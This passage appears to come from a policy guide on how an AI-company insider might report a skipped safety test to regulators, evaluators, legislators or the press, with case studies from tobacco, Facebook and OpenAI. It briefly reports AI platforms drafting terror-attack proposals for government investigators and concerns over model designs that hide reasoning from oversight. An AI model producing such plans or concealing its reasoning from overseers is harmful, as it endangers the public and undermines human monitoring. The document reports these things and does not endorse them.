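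The tobacco companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Congress had never given the FDA authority over tobacco. Wigand had found officials who understood him and were willing to act, but the agency had no legal power to regulate tobacco until Congress granted it in 2009, fifteen years after he first talked to them.

State attorneys general did better. In November 1995 Wigand gave sworn evidence in Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry, despite a Kentucky court order that Brown & Williamson had obtained to keep him quiet. In 1998 the largest companies reached a settlement with 46 states that required them to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to accept limits on their marketing. (Mississippi and three other states had settled separately.)

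Wigand's evidence was one of several things that contributed to the settlement. Mississippi had filed its suit in May 1994, a year and a half before he testified. That same year, thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's internal documents, copied by a paralegal named Merrell Williams, reached the press and Congress. More states later joined the litigation, and each one raised the amount the companies could lose. Wigand strengthened the case because he could explain, as an insider, what the documents meant, but nobody can say how much smaller the settlement would have been without him.

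The states claimed that the tobacco companies' conduct had cost them money for treating sick smokers, an ordinary legal claim that didn't depend on any authority over tobacco. California's suit against OpenAI likewise applies an old law, public nuisance, to a new danger. Mississippi's complaint against the tobacco companies also included a public nuisance claim, but they settled before it could be tested at trial. Bonta's claim is therefore less secure than the tobacco settlement might suggest, and an insider who gives him evidence should expect years of argument about whether the law applies.

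Giving evidence in an official investigation can also protect the insider. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees who give information to a public body conducting an investigation, provided they reasonably believe the information reveals a violation of law. An OpenAI employee who answers Bonta's call for information is better protected than one who writes unprompted to an agency with no open case.

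### The complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive any reward for that information. OpenAI denied that its policy had ever barred such disclosures. In October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns, which Transformer connects to the dispute over the agreements.

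The SEC was a suitable recipient for the whistleblowers' report. Its rule against obstructing reports applies to private companies as well as listed ones, and in 2023 the agency had fined a private energy company, Monolith Resources, $225,000 over separation agreements that made employees give up whistleblower rewards. The breach the whistleblowers alleged was in the text of the agreements, so the SEC's lawyers could assess it without any knowledge of AI.

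But the SEC does not appear to have taken any public action against OpenAI over them, and the company changed its policy after the newspaper story as well as the complaint. OpenAI had already begun to retreat in May 2024, when it released many departing employees from their non-disparagement terms after reports that they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. It may have published its policy because it feared the SEC, because the publicity had embarrassed it, or because it had already decided to loosen its rules. We don't know which, so an insider cannot take this case as evidence that the SEC gets results, and it is better evidence that a formal complaint gives reporters something definite to write about.

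### The appeals over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2024 and 2025 it planned to turn its business into a company that the nonprofit would no longer control. In April 2025 a group that included former employees wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to stop the plan. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

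California's investigation began before the former employees sent their letter, so OpenAI's change of plan doesn't show that the letter worked. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), published when OpenAI completed a revised restructuring in October 2025, said that the office had been investigating for a year and a half, which puts the start around April 2024. OpenAI attributed its change of plan to talks with the two attorneys general and with civic leaders. The letter may have strengthened the officials' resolve or given them better arguments, but they were already negotiating with the company when it was sent.

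The attorneys general could get results because state law makes them responsible for protecting charitable assets. OpenAI could hardly complete the restructuring if they sued it, so for a time it needed something close to their approval. They used that power to obtain promises about safety, and the arrangements they accepted keep a safety committee that can halt the release of a model. Insiders would benefit from knowing when a company needs an official's consent, even for something unrelated to testing, because that official then has unusual power to ask for other things.

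The case is less informative about disclosing secrets, because the letter mostly made a legal argument about OpenAI's charitable purpose that needed only public facts. Its authors' experience inside the company led officials and reporters to take the argument more seriously, which may be a reason for some insiders to sign a public argument and leave out confidential material.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

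Outside evaluators sometimes learn more about a developer than officials do. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, examine some of its internal records. Their report showed how large the attack had been. However, they could see only what OpenAI agreed to show them. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report published by KJZZ, notes that they described their investigation as brief.

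On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the inquiry into the attack. The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

During the summer, the researchers had pressed for companies to avoid designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning. Balesni discussed a proposal on this with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised the conversation and that he removed company secrets first. METR later hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse records of the attack. Korbak communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

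On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that showed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had set their messages with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, the company dismissed all three. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the researchers deny sharing any outside the company.

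The two sides disagree about why it happened:

| | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Told verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, with no details | All three broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once |
| Balesni | Told he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Using Signal was not approved, but was not the only reason |
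| Wang | Told it was for accessing an executive's email, which she says she opened by mistake and reported | The company had no problem with the access itself |
| The real motive | Balesni calls the stated reasons a pretext, and Korbak believes his safety concerns were the cause | Raising concerns had nothing to do with it |

Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published. The leaders gave no details, explaining that they generally keep employment matters private. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak's answer to the complaint about his contacts: "talking to METR was my job".

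Outsiders can't tell who is right. If OpenAI has good evidence of a serious breach, it hasn't made that evidence public, and nobody has published a written explanation that the researchers could answer point by point. The researchers have an interest in saying that the company punished them for their views. The leak investigation gives OpenAI a motive unrelated to their safety work, but the people it suspected were among those most likely to talk to outside safety groups, so both explanations could be true.

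OpenAI had an earlier, similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. These two disputed episodes would make a cautious employee hesitate, though they don't establish a policy.

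The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to distance itself from METR, but so far it has not. Its leaders said they agreed with the researchers' recommendations on outside assessment, and later in October the company announced that it had run a pilot in which people from METR and Redwood were embedded to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings that METR could share. In the same month, Anthropic announced a deal to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, and said its own employees should share information with them, except in categories such as the design of its models.

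Access for evaluators does little good if employees are afraid to talk to them. Korbak said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to third parties or raise safety concerns, and Wang worried that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on" (The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*). Both have a stake in the dispute, and nobody has measured how many employees have stopped speaking up. But whichever side's account is true, an employee who hears that colleagues lost their jobs after talking to an evaluator, and can't find out what they did wrong, doesn't know which conversations are safe.

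The episode makes METR a riskier choice for the engineer than its reputation for expertise would suggest. The law would probably not protect her, and even an employee whose job included talking to METR lost that job in a dispute partly about how he communicated with it. Disappearing messages may protect her if someone steals her phone, but her employer's investigators can see them as an attempt to hide evidence. METR might not be able to help her afterwards. It declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals, and it needs OpenAI's cooperation to continue its work there.

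If her company has authorised staff to talk to an evaluator, as Anthropic has, she should check that the written rule covers the schedule before she says anything. She should then use only the channels the company has approved. If the company has no such rule, she could have a lawyer ask METR, without naming her or her employer, whether the missing test is as serious as she thinks. She could then take the answer to an official the law allows her to tell.

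## Testifying to legislators

Regulators and prosecutors can enforce only the rules legislators have given them, as Jeffrey Wigand's dealings with the Food and Drug Administration showed. If the engineer thinks the underlying problem is that no rule clearly required her company to run the test, a legislator is an obvious person to tell.

### What a legislature can and cannot do

A committee of Congress can order a company to hand over documents and make its executives testify under oath, even if no one has broken a law. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court held that Congress needs this power in order to legislate, so a committee need only show that the evidence might help it make laws. This helps the engineer, who may be unable to prove that the broken promise was illegal. A hearing also creates a public record that investors and state prosecutors can read. If an executive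 testifies that the company runs every test it promises, knowing that the schedule shows otherwise, he has probably committed a crime.

After hearing testimony, Congress can write a rule where none exists. But it can't stop an AI release planned for next month, because no committee can order a company to stop selling a product, and a new law has to pass both houses and get the president's signature, which takes months at best. Even getting documents can be slow. If a company defies a subpoena, the House or Senate can go to court itself or ask the Justice Department to prosecute the company for contempt, but the department may decline.

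These powers belong to committees, and in practice mostly to their chairs, so other members can only make requests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter in which twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect the company's whistleblowers and keep its model pause in place until independent oversight exists. The Democrats were in the minority, so OpenAI did not have to answer.

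This difference affects the engineer's comparison. In the earlier table, telling the legislator raised the chance of an investigation by 0.25. If she told a member who could only write letters, the increase might be 0.05. The legislator's total before the release would then drop from 9.5 to 3.5, well below the safety institute's 7.5.

### Briefings, closed sessions and open hearings

An insider can give evidence to legislators in several ways, and only one of them involves an audience.

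| Form | Who hears it | Record | Main use to an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | Legislators or, more often, their staff | Usually just notes | Explaining the problem and finding out whether anyone will act |
| Transcribed interview | Committee staff and sometimes members | A transcript that the committee may publish later | Giving a full account without an audience |
| Closed session | Members of the committee | A transcript, usually secret | Describing dangerous details |
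| Open hearing | Anyone | Public transcript and video | Putting pressure on a company and building support for a law |

A private briefing is the easiest to arrange, since the engineer could get one by calling a legislator's office. Briefings can also be high-profile. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported plans for a private meeting of senators from both parties on September 16 with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

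Transcribed interviews have become more common, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Congressional Investigations Outlook*, but politicians disagree about whether they are enough. When House committees arranged to interview the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia in private in December 2026, Representative Gregory Meeks said that the interview "should not replace a public hearing" (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

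Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), campaigners at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, make the main argument against closed proceedings on AI. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* criticises the nine "AI Insight Forums" that Chuck Schumer organised as Senate majority leader, which were closed to the press and the public. Technology executives got extraordinary access to senators, outsiders could not assess their claims, and the Senate never released a comprehensive record. The resulting report emphasised funding and contained little on guardrails. Hickok and Rotenberg also think the secrecy helped kill several bipartisan bills, because the press and the public understood little about the proposals or why they were needed.

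That last claim is the weakest, because Schumer blames Republicans for walking away from the negotiations, and Congress has also failed to pass AI laws after open hearings. The complaints about access and records are much stronger, but they apply more to private meetings with invited executives than to a closed session where a committee questions an insider and keeps a transcript.

Some evidence may be better heard in private. In a closed session, a witness can explain what a missing test looks for without revealing it to attackers. Her name may stay out of the newspapers, and senators can ask basic questions without public embarrassment. The legal immunity for revealing trade secrets to officials covers only disclosures made in confidence, which is another reason to keep the schedule itself out of an open hearing.

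Hickok and Rotenberg point out that even the 9/11 Commission, which dealt with national security, held public hearings. It heard 160 witnesses at those hearings, but it also interviewed more than 1,200 people, most of them in private. A similar mixture would suit the engineer, who could give committee staff the details in a private interview and let the members question her company's executives in public.

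### Who has immunity

The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from being questioned "in any other Place" about what they say in either house. *Gravel v. United States* (1972) is the leading case on how far this protection extends. In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska obtained a copy of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg had leaked. Gravel called a night-time meeting of the public buildings subcommittee he chaired, read aloud from the papers and placed them in the subcommittee's record. He then arranged for Beacon Press, a private publisher, to print them. When a grand jury investigating the leak summoned his aide, Leonard Rodberg, Gravel went to court to stop the questioning.

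The Supreme Court held that Gravel had complete immunity for what he did at the meeting, and that an aide shares a senator's immunity for work that the clause would cover if the senator did it himself. Publishing the papers through Beacon Press was not part of legislating, so the clause did not cover it. The clause also did not stop the grand jury from asking Rodberg where the papers had come from, as long as the questions did not concern a legislative act.

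A senator could therefore read the engineer's schedule into the record of a hearing, and her company could not sue him for it, but the clause would not protect her. Prosecutors charged Ellsberg, and he avoided a possible prison sentence only because a judge threw out the case over government misconduct. The engineer's documents are not classified, so she is unlikely to face anything that serious, but her company could still fire her or sue her over her confidentiality agreement.

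A committee can help an employee by subpoenaing her, because her company will find it harder to justify punishing her for evidence that the law required her to give, and some witnesses ask for a subpoena for that reason. Federal law makes it a crime to intimidate a congressional witness, but it gives employees of private companies no general right to get their jobs back. British witnesses are better off in one respect, because parliamentary privilege covers what they tell a committee as well as what its members say.

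### Evidence on whether hearings change conduct

Most of the research on congressional oversight is about government agencies. The legal scholar Brian Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State* (2018), compared agency problems that committees had examined in hearings with similar problems that they had not, and found that those examined in hearings were less likely to recur. The study was observational, so the hearings may not have caused the difference. Committees choose their subjects, and they may prefer problems already in the news, which an agency might have fixed anyway.

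An agency also has reasons to please Congress that a company lacks. Congress sets the agency's budget, the Senate usually confirms its head, and the same committee can call that person back next year. An AI developer gets most of its money from customers and investors. Feinstein's result is therefore weak evidence about how the engineer's employer would react to a hearing, but it is more relevant to the officials who are supposed to be monitoring it. If a committee asked the people who run the voluntary early-access scheme why they had not noticed a skipped test, those officials might well ask for test results next time.

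For *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), the political scientist Ju Yeon Park measured grandstanding in the transcripts of almost 13,000 House committee hearings held between 1997 and 2016. People rated a sample of statements for how far the speaker was sending a political message instead of seeking information, and a computer model trained on these ratings scored the rest. Members grandstanded more when they had little power over policy, such as when the other party held both Congress and the White House, or when they sat on committees on subjects that the president dominates, such as foreign affairs. In later work, Park found that voters tend to reward grandstanding at the next election.

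Park measured how legislators behave, so her findings probably apply better to hearings about companies than Feinstein's do. They suggest that the engineer should look for a committee chair who could use her evidence in a bill or an investigation. They are also discouraging for AI hearings, because legislators who expect the president to veto their bills have less to gain from asking careful questions.

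For private companies there are only individual cases. In one of the clearest, a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising site, in October 2015, and he refused to comply. The Senate voted 96–0 in March 2016 to take him to court, and a judge ordered him to hand over the documents that August. The subcommittee learned from them that the company had been editing advertisements to remove signs of child sex trafficking. Backpage closed its adult section in January 2017, on the day the subcommittee published its report and the day before the hearing, though many of the advertisements moved to its dating pages. Congress passed a law on the subject in 2018.

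Like Backpage, OpenAI acted just before a hearing. In September 2025, it announced new protections for teenage users a few hours before parents told a Senate subcommittee that chatbots had harmed their children. According to the law firm Skadden, the subcommittee later asked major AI companies for information about their chatbot policies. OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, so the hearing may have affected only the timing of the announcement. Still, having her company on the witness list might help the engineer more than anything its executives say at the hearing.

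### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, left the company in 2021 with copies of thousands of pages of internal documents. She went to the press, a regulator and Congress at almost the same time. The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on the documents in mid-September. Her lawyers filed complaints with the SEC alleging that Facebook had misled investors, and on October 5 she testified to a Senate subcommittee, which also had copies of the documents.

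Facebook made its clearest concession before Haugen testified. On September 27 it paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13. Two weeks earlier, the *Journal* had reported that, according to Facebook's own research, Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies, and a Facebook executive was due to testify to senators on September 30. The report and the upcoming hearing probably mattered more than Haugen's testimony, but both depended on her documents.

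Congress did not pass a law in response to Frances Haugen's testimony about Facebook. Senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act four months after she testified, and it passed the Senate 91–3 in July 2024, but it lapsed without passing the House. The SEC does not appear to have taken any public action on her complaints, but dozens of states sued Facebook's parent company in October 2023 over harm to young users.

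She had more success abroad, or at least better timing. Within five weeks of testifying in Washington, she had also given evidence to committees of the British and European parliaments, both of which were already considering a bill. The EU adopted its Digital Services Act in 2022 and Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023. Legislators who are already amending a bill can use a witness's evidence within weeks, whereas the American senators first had to draft one. An insider who wants a new rule would do well to find out which bills are open for amendment, and in which country.

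### The Senate hearing of September 2024

Four former insiders testified to the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law in September 2024. William Saunders had been on OpenAI's technical staff and Helen Toner on its board. Margaret Mitchell had been a research scientist at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked on safety teams at Meta.

Saunders gave the most specific evidence. According to The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*, he said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He described only past weaknesses and gave no technical details, so he informed senators of the poor security while revealing very little that attackers could use. Harris said that Meta no longer had either of the safety teams he had worked on, according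 to TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*. Mitchell said that people who focus on safety and ethics are less likely to get promoted.

The witnesses called for similar measures, including independent audits, mandatory transparency for high-risk systems, more technical expertise in government and better protection for whistleblowers. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said he would soon present a draft bill. Four months later, Republicans took control of the Senate and he lost the chairmanship.

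Parts of the witnesses' programme reached Congress in two bills. One was Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The other, which Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed in September 2025, would require developers to put advanced systems through a government evaluation programme before release. Neither had become law by December 2026. It is hard to know whether the hearing helped produce them, because AI employees had publicly asked for whistleblower protection three months before the hearing, and Blumenthal and Hawley had been working on AI rules since 2023.

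The Decoder reports that in the week of the hearing OpenAI gave a safety committee led by Zico Kolter extensive powers to monitor how the company develops and releases models. OpenAI had started the review that led to this in May, so the timing may have been a coincidence. None of the four witnesses was trying to stop a particular release, so the hearing is a poor guide to what the engineer could achieve before the release in her case.

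### The New York City hearing

In October 2026, the New York City Council questioned executives from most of the leading frontier AI developers under oath. Stan (2026), in *'These firms owe it to the public'*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had agreed to appear. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had not agreed. On September 28, the Council's speaker, Julie Menin, used her subpoena power for the first time to summon the company, according to Tissera (2026), in *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI*. The company replied that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend the hearing, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*.

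The hearing on October 5 lasted nearly ten hours. Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, told the Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path. He suggested slowing frontier development so that scientists have time to learn how to control the models (The Korea Times, *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*). Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, joined by video. Kokotajlo quoted a current OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more and increasingly relies on the models' explanations of it (OhmyNews, *"AI 인류 장악 확률 33%"... 이조차 낙관적이라는 연구원의 증언*).

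The companies' answers were less informative. Menin asked each of them to quantify the worst-case risk. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she did not know, and that even a 1% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best", according to an Associated Press report on the Boston 25 News site. Asked about OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers a few days earlier, Dwyer said she had not been involved and did not know whether they had lost their jobs for sharing information, Dugan reported for the *Wall Street Journal*.

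SpaceXAI failed to appear, and the city threatened to ask a state judge to enforce the subpoena, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*. The company then sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a government affairs manager, who testified by video on October 16. The Council also heard that day from Devin Kim, who alleges that SpaceXAI fired him for raising safety concerns about Grok. Kim said that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on AI safety training in his time there. Castillo Madrid testified under oath that she knew nothing about his dismissal or allegations, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. The committee's chair, Carmen De La Rosa, found the company unable to answer basic questions, according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’*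 (2026).

The Council got testimony from an unwilling company 18 days after the subpoena, far faster than the Senate did with Backpage. But both OpenAI and SpaceXAI sent witnesses who could truthfully say they didn't know. A subpoena addressed to a company generally lets the company pick its witness. An insider can help legislators avoid this by telling them, before they send the subpoena, which manager made the decision.

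Kim's evidence was also the kind that legislators can use most, because they can check it. A committee could ask SpaceXAI how many people work on safety training and compare the answer with Kim's figure of three, whereas nobody can check Coxon's forecast against a company's records. The engineer's schedule would be useful in the same way, and more so if her employer had already made a promise under oath. At the October 5 hearing, Menin pressed the companies to commit to holding back any model that failed internal or external safety tests, according to ABC Color's *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX sobre los riesgos* (2026).

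The Council was considering ten bills, including proposals to require third-party approval of AI systems in the city, ensure that a human can shut a model down, and give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. The whistleblower proposal would offer insiders a reward that state and federal AI laws do not. None of the bills appears to have passed by the end of October, and a city would probably have trouble regulating decisions made at a company's headquarters in California. The hearing does not seem to have delayed any model.

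### Prospects in the new Congress

Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, at about the time the engineer's company plans to release its model. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They also have a political reason to act, since 56% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

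These majorities are big enough to let Democrats investigate companies but not to pass laws alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. President Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax", and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that he trusts the companies' "morally binding" pledge to police themselves. He might sign a narrow bill with strong Republican support, but a law that lets the government block a release looks unlikely while he is in office.

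The more ambitious bills would create something close to a licensing authority. Representative Pramila Jayapal has introduced one that would require every AI company operating in the United States to obtain a public charter. The FRONTIER Act has better prospects, but its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Lau and colleagues relay a report that the new version would expand incident reporting. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1. If he drops out, a stronger bill may be less likely to become law.

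A governor can veto a bill even when legislators overwhelmingly support it. New York's legislature passed a bill almost unanimously that would have made AI companies warn users that a system's output may be inaccurate. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November after trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). She said the bill was too broad and might be unconstitutional. She is not opposed to regulating AI in general, since she had signed tougher rules on chatbots for children the previous month. Compulsory testing would demand more of companies than a one-sentence warning, so an engineer hoping for it will probably have to wait a long time.

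Congress can investigate without the president's signature. The incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee is preparing hearings after government investigators got the four most-used AI platforms to draw up proposals for a terrorist attack (CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*). Democrats have signalled that they will look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A Senate investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack has been under way since September, according to International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026). Before the election, the law firm King & Spalding predicted in *Where do we go from here* that a Democratic House would turn to private companies when the administration refused to hand over information.

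Much of this may never happen. Most of the promises that Hendrix and Jackson collected in late November concern Nvidia and its chip sales to China, which could take up much of the committees' time. Some incoming chairs are also lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees. Until they settle that dispute, an insider can't be sure which committee will handle frontier models.

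A new bipartisan group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. It may be a good first contact for someone with a technical warning, though a caucus can't issue subpoenas. The engineer doesn't need to wait until January to approach anyone. The incoming chairs' staff are deciding in December what to ask her company for first, so a briefing now could shape that request.

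## Going to the press or directly to the public

A legislator's staff may take weeks to decide whether a warning is worth pursuing. A reporter can publish within days, and the engineer could post the schedule herself tonight. Going to a reporter and posting directly carry different risks, though people often call both "going public."

A journalist at a careful outlet will try to confirm that the schedule is genuine, ask the company for comment, and decide with an editor what to leave out. The outlet can usually publish the story without naming the engineer. If she posts the schedule herself, she controls the wording and timing, but readers have only her word that it is real. Posting under her own name identifies her to her employer at once, but posting anonymously gives readers even less reason to believe her.

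A reporter's request for comment can help the engineer as well as the company. If a contractor ran an equivalent test, the company will tell the reporter, and a mistaken story probably won't appear. If the company has no good answer, its managers have a few days to put the test back on the schedule before anyone reads about it. But the managers will also learn from the request that somebody has talked.

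The engineer should agree on terms before she says anything, including whether the reporter may name her, quote her or print the schedule. Reporters generally don't feel bound by conditions that a source adds afterwards. California's shield law stops courts from holding a reporter in contempt for refusing to name a source, but it doesn't stop a company from checking who opened the file.

### How publicity works without a regulator

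Newspapers and their readers can't order a company to run a test, so publicity has to work through people whose cooperation the company needs or who can make trouble for it, chiefly customers, investors, staff and government officials.

Customers and investors respond best to disclosures they can understand without help. A parent who reads that a company lets its chatbot flirt with children doesn't need technical training to get angry, and can delete the app. A disputed forecast gives customers much less to act on, and may even help the company, since a warning that its models could overpower humanity implies that they are very capable.

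Staff can resign, refuse work or sign letters, and frontier developers compete hard for a small number of researchers. Staff also care about practices that affect them, and they can judge technical claims that customers can't. But they have usually heard the forecasts already and decided to stay. They are more likely to act on a story that reveals something management kept from them. In the engineer's case, few colleagues may know that the test is off the schedule.

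An official can ignore a private letter, but once a newspaper has printed the facts, reporters and voters may ask him what he did about them. Publicity can partly make up for the lack of a duty to respond in AI, though it can't give him expertise or legal powers. Publicity works best for a documented practice that may break an existing rule. If the concern is a forecast, he has no breach to investigate and can usually only hold a hearing or propose a law.

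Telling both officials and the press can therefore achieve more than the two would separately. Suppose, using invented figures, that a prosecutor who receives the engineer's letter has a 10% chance of getting the test reinstated, and a news story has a 15% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or about 24%. If the story also raises the prosecutor's chance to 40%, because he now has to explain himself, the total rises to 1 − 0.6 × 0.85, or 49%. Most of the gain in this example comes from the story's effect on the prosecutor.

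### What studies of publicity found

Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2008), in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, studied Russia between 1999 and 2002, when the law did little to protect shareholders. The investment fund Hermitage tried to shame companies that cheated their shareholders by getting the British and American press to write about them. The coverage made a company more likely to reverse the abuse. Newspapers might have preferred to cover abuses that were about to end anyway, so the economists also looked only at the coverage they could predict from the fund's shareholdings at the start of the period, and the effect remained. The coverage seems to have worked partly by damaging the companies' reputations abroad and partly by pushing Russian regulators to act.

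This study is the closest to the engineer's position, because the official bodies were weak and a well-informed party took the story to the press. However, the fund could campaign for years, and it exposed abuses that had already happened.

In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions. Workplaces fined just above the cutoff are much like those fined just below it, so comparing the two groups isolates the effect of the publicity. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, found that publicising one workplace's violations led others to comply better and have fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

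An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), reports that workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations after a press release. The draft equated a press release with "at least 40" inspections, so the figure evidently depends a good deal on the assumptions. The improvement appeared only where unions were strong, presumably because workers elsewhere could do little with the information. Most AI researchers have no union, but they are hard to replace, which may give them similar power.

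A regulator, OSHA, wrote the press releases in Johnson's study. It had already inspected the workplace and fined the employer, so readers had little reason to doubt the facts. The study therefore supports combining publicity with official action, not choosing the press over a regulator. It also measured how other employers behaved, so if the result carries over to AI, exposing the engineer's company might lead its rivals to run their own tests, whether or not it delays the release.

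The study provides little evidence about posting on social media, because OSHA sent its releases to local newspapers and the trade press. In an article published by the American Economic Association, Johnson called the effect of social media an interesting question for future research.

Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2021), in *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town*, studied 26,450 violations at 10,647 facilities of listed American companies between 2000 and 2017. In the three years after a local newspaper closed, violations at nearby facilities rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, compared with facilities in places where no paper had closed.

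Heese and colleagues found that the effect was concentrated among more visible companies and in counties with only one paper. A failing local economy might both close a newspaper and tempt companies to cut corners, but it would not easily explain that pattern. The effect also appeared when they used the spread of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers, to predict which papers would close.

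A 1.1% rise is small, although the data include only violations that an agency detected and penalised. The study also measures the deterrent effect of a newspaper's continuing presence, not the effect of a single story. Heese and colleagues call the wider evidence mixed, and cite Core and colleagues (2008), who found that companies did not change executives' pay in response to press coverage.

All these studies concern conduct that had already happened, and the two American ones concern violations that an agency could punish. A forecast that a lawful product will be dangerous involves neither. The engineer's case is closer to those in the studies because she has documents, especially if skipping the test broke SB 53.

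### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Three disclosures about AI companies show how much depends on what the insider or reporter reveals.

| | OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024 | Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What came out | Terms that threatened departing staff's shares | A written rule allowing romantic chats with children | A forecast of catastrophe, and a claim that insiders share it |
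| Who published it | A former employee, then Vox | Reuters | Coxon himself, alongside a newspaper interview |
| First visible change | OpenAI dropped the threat within a day | Meta deleted the passages before the story ran | Two companies promised outside evaluators more access within four days |
| What else could explain it | Senior safety staff had just resigned | Earlier reporting on the same chatbots | Recent AI break-ins and existing calls to slow down |

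Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and safety at OpenAI, announced in April 2024 that he had resigned. His first posts did not mention an exit agreement, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. On May 11 he confirmed on LessWrong, an online forum, that he had refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. He believed the refusal had cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

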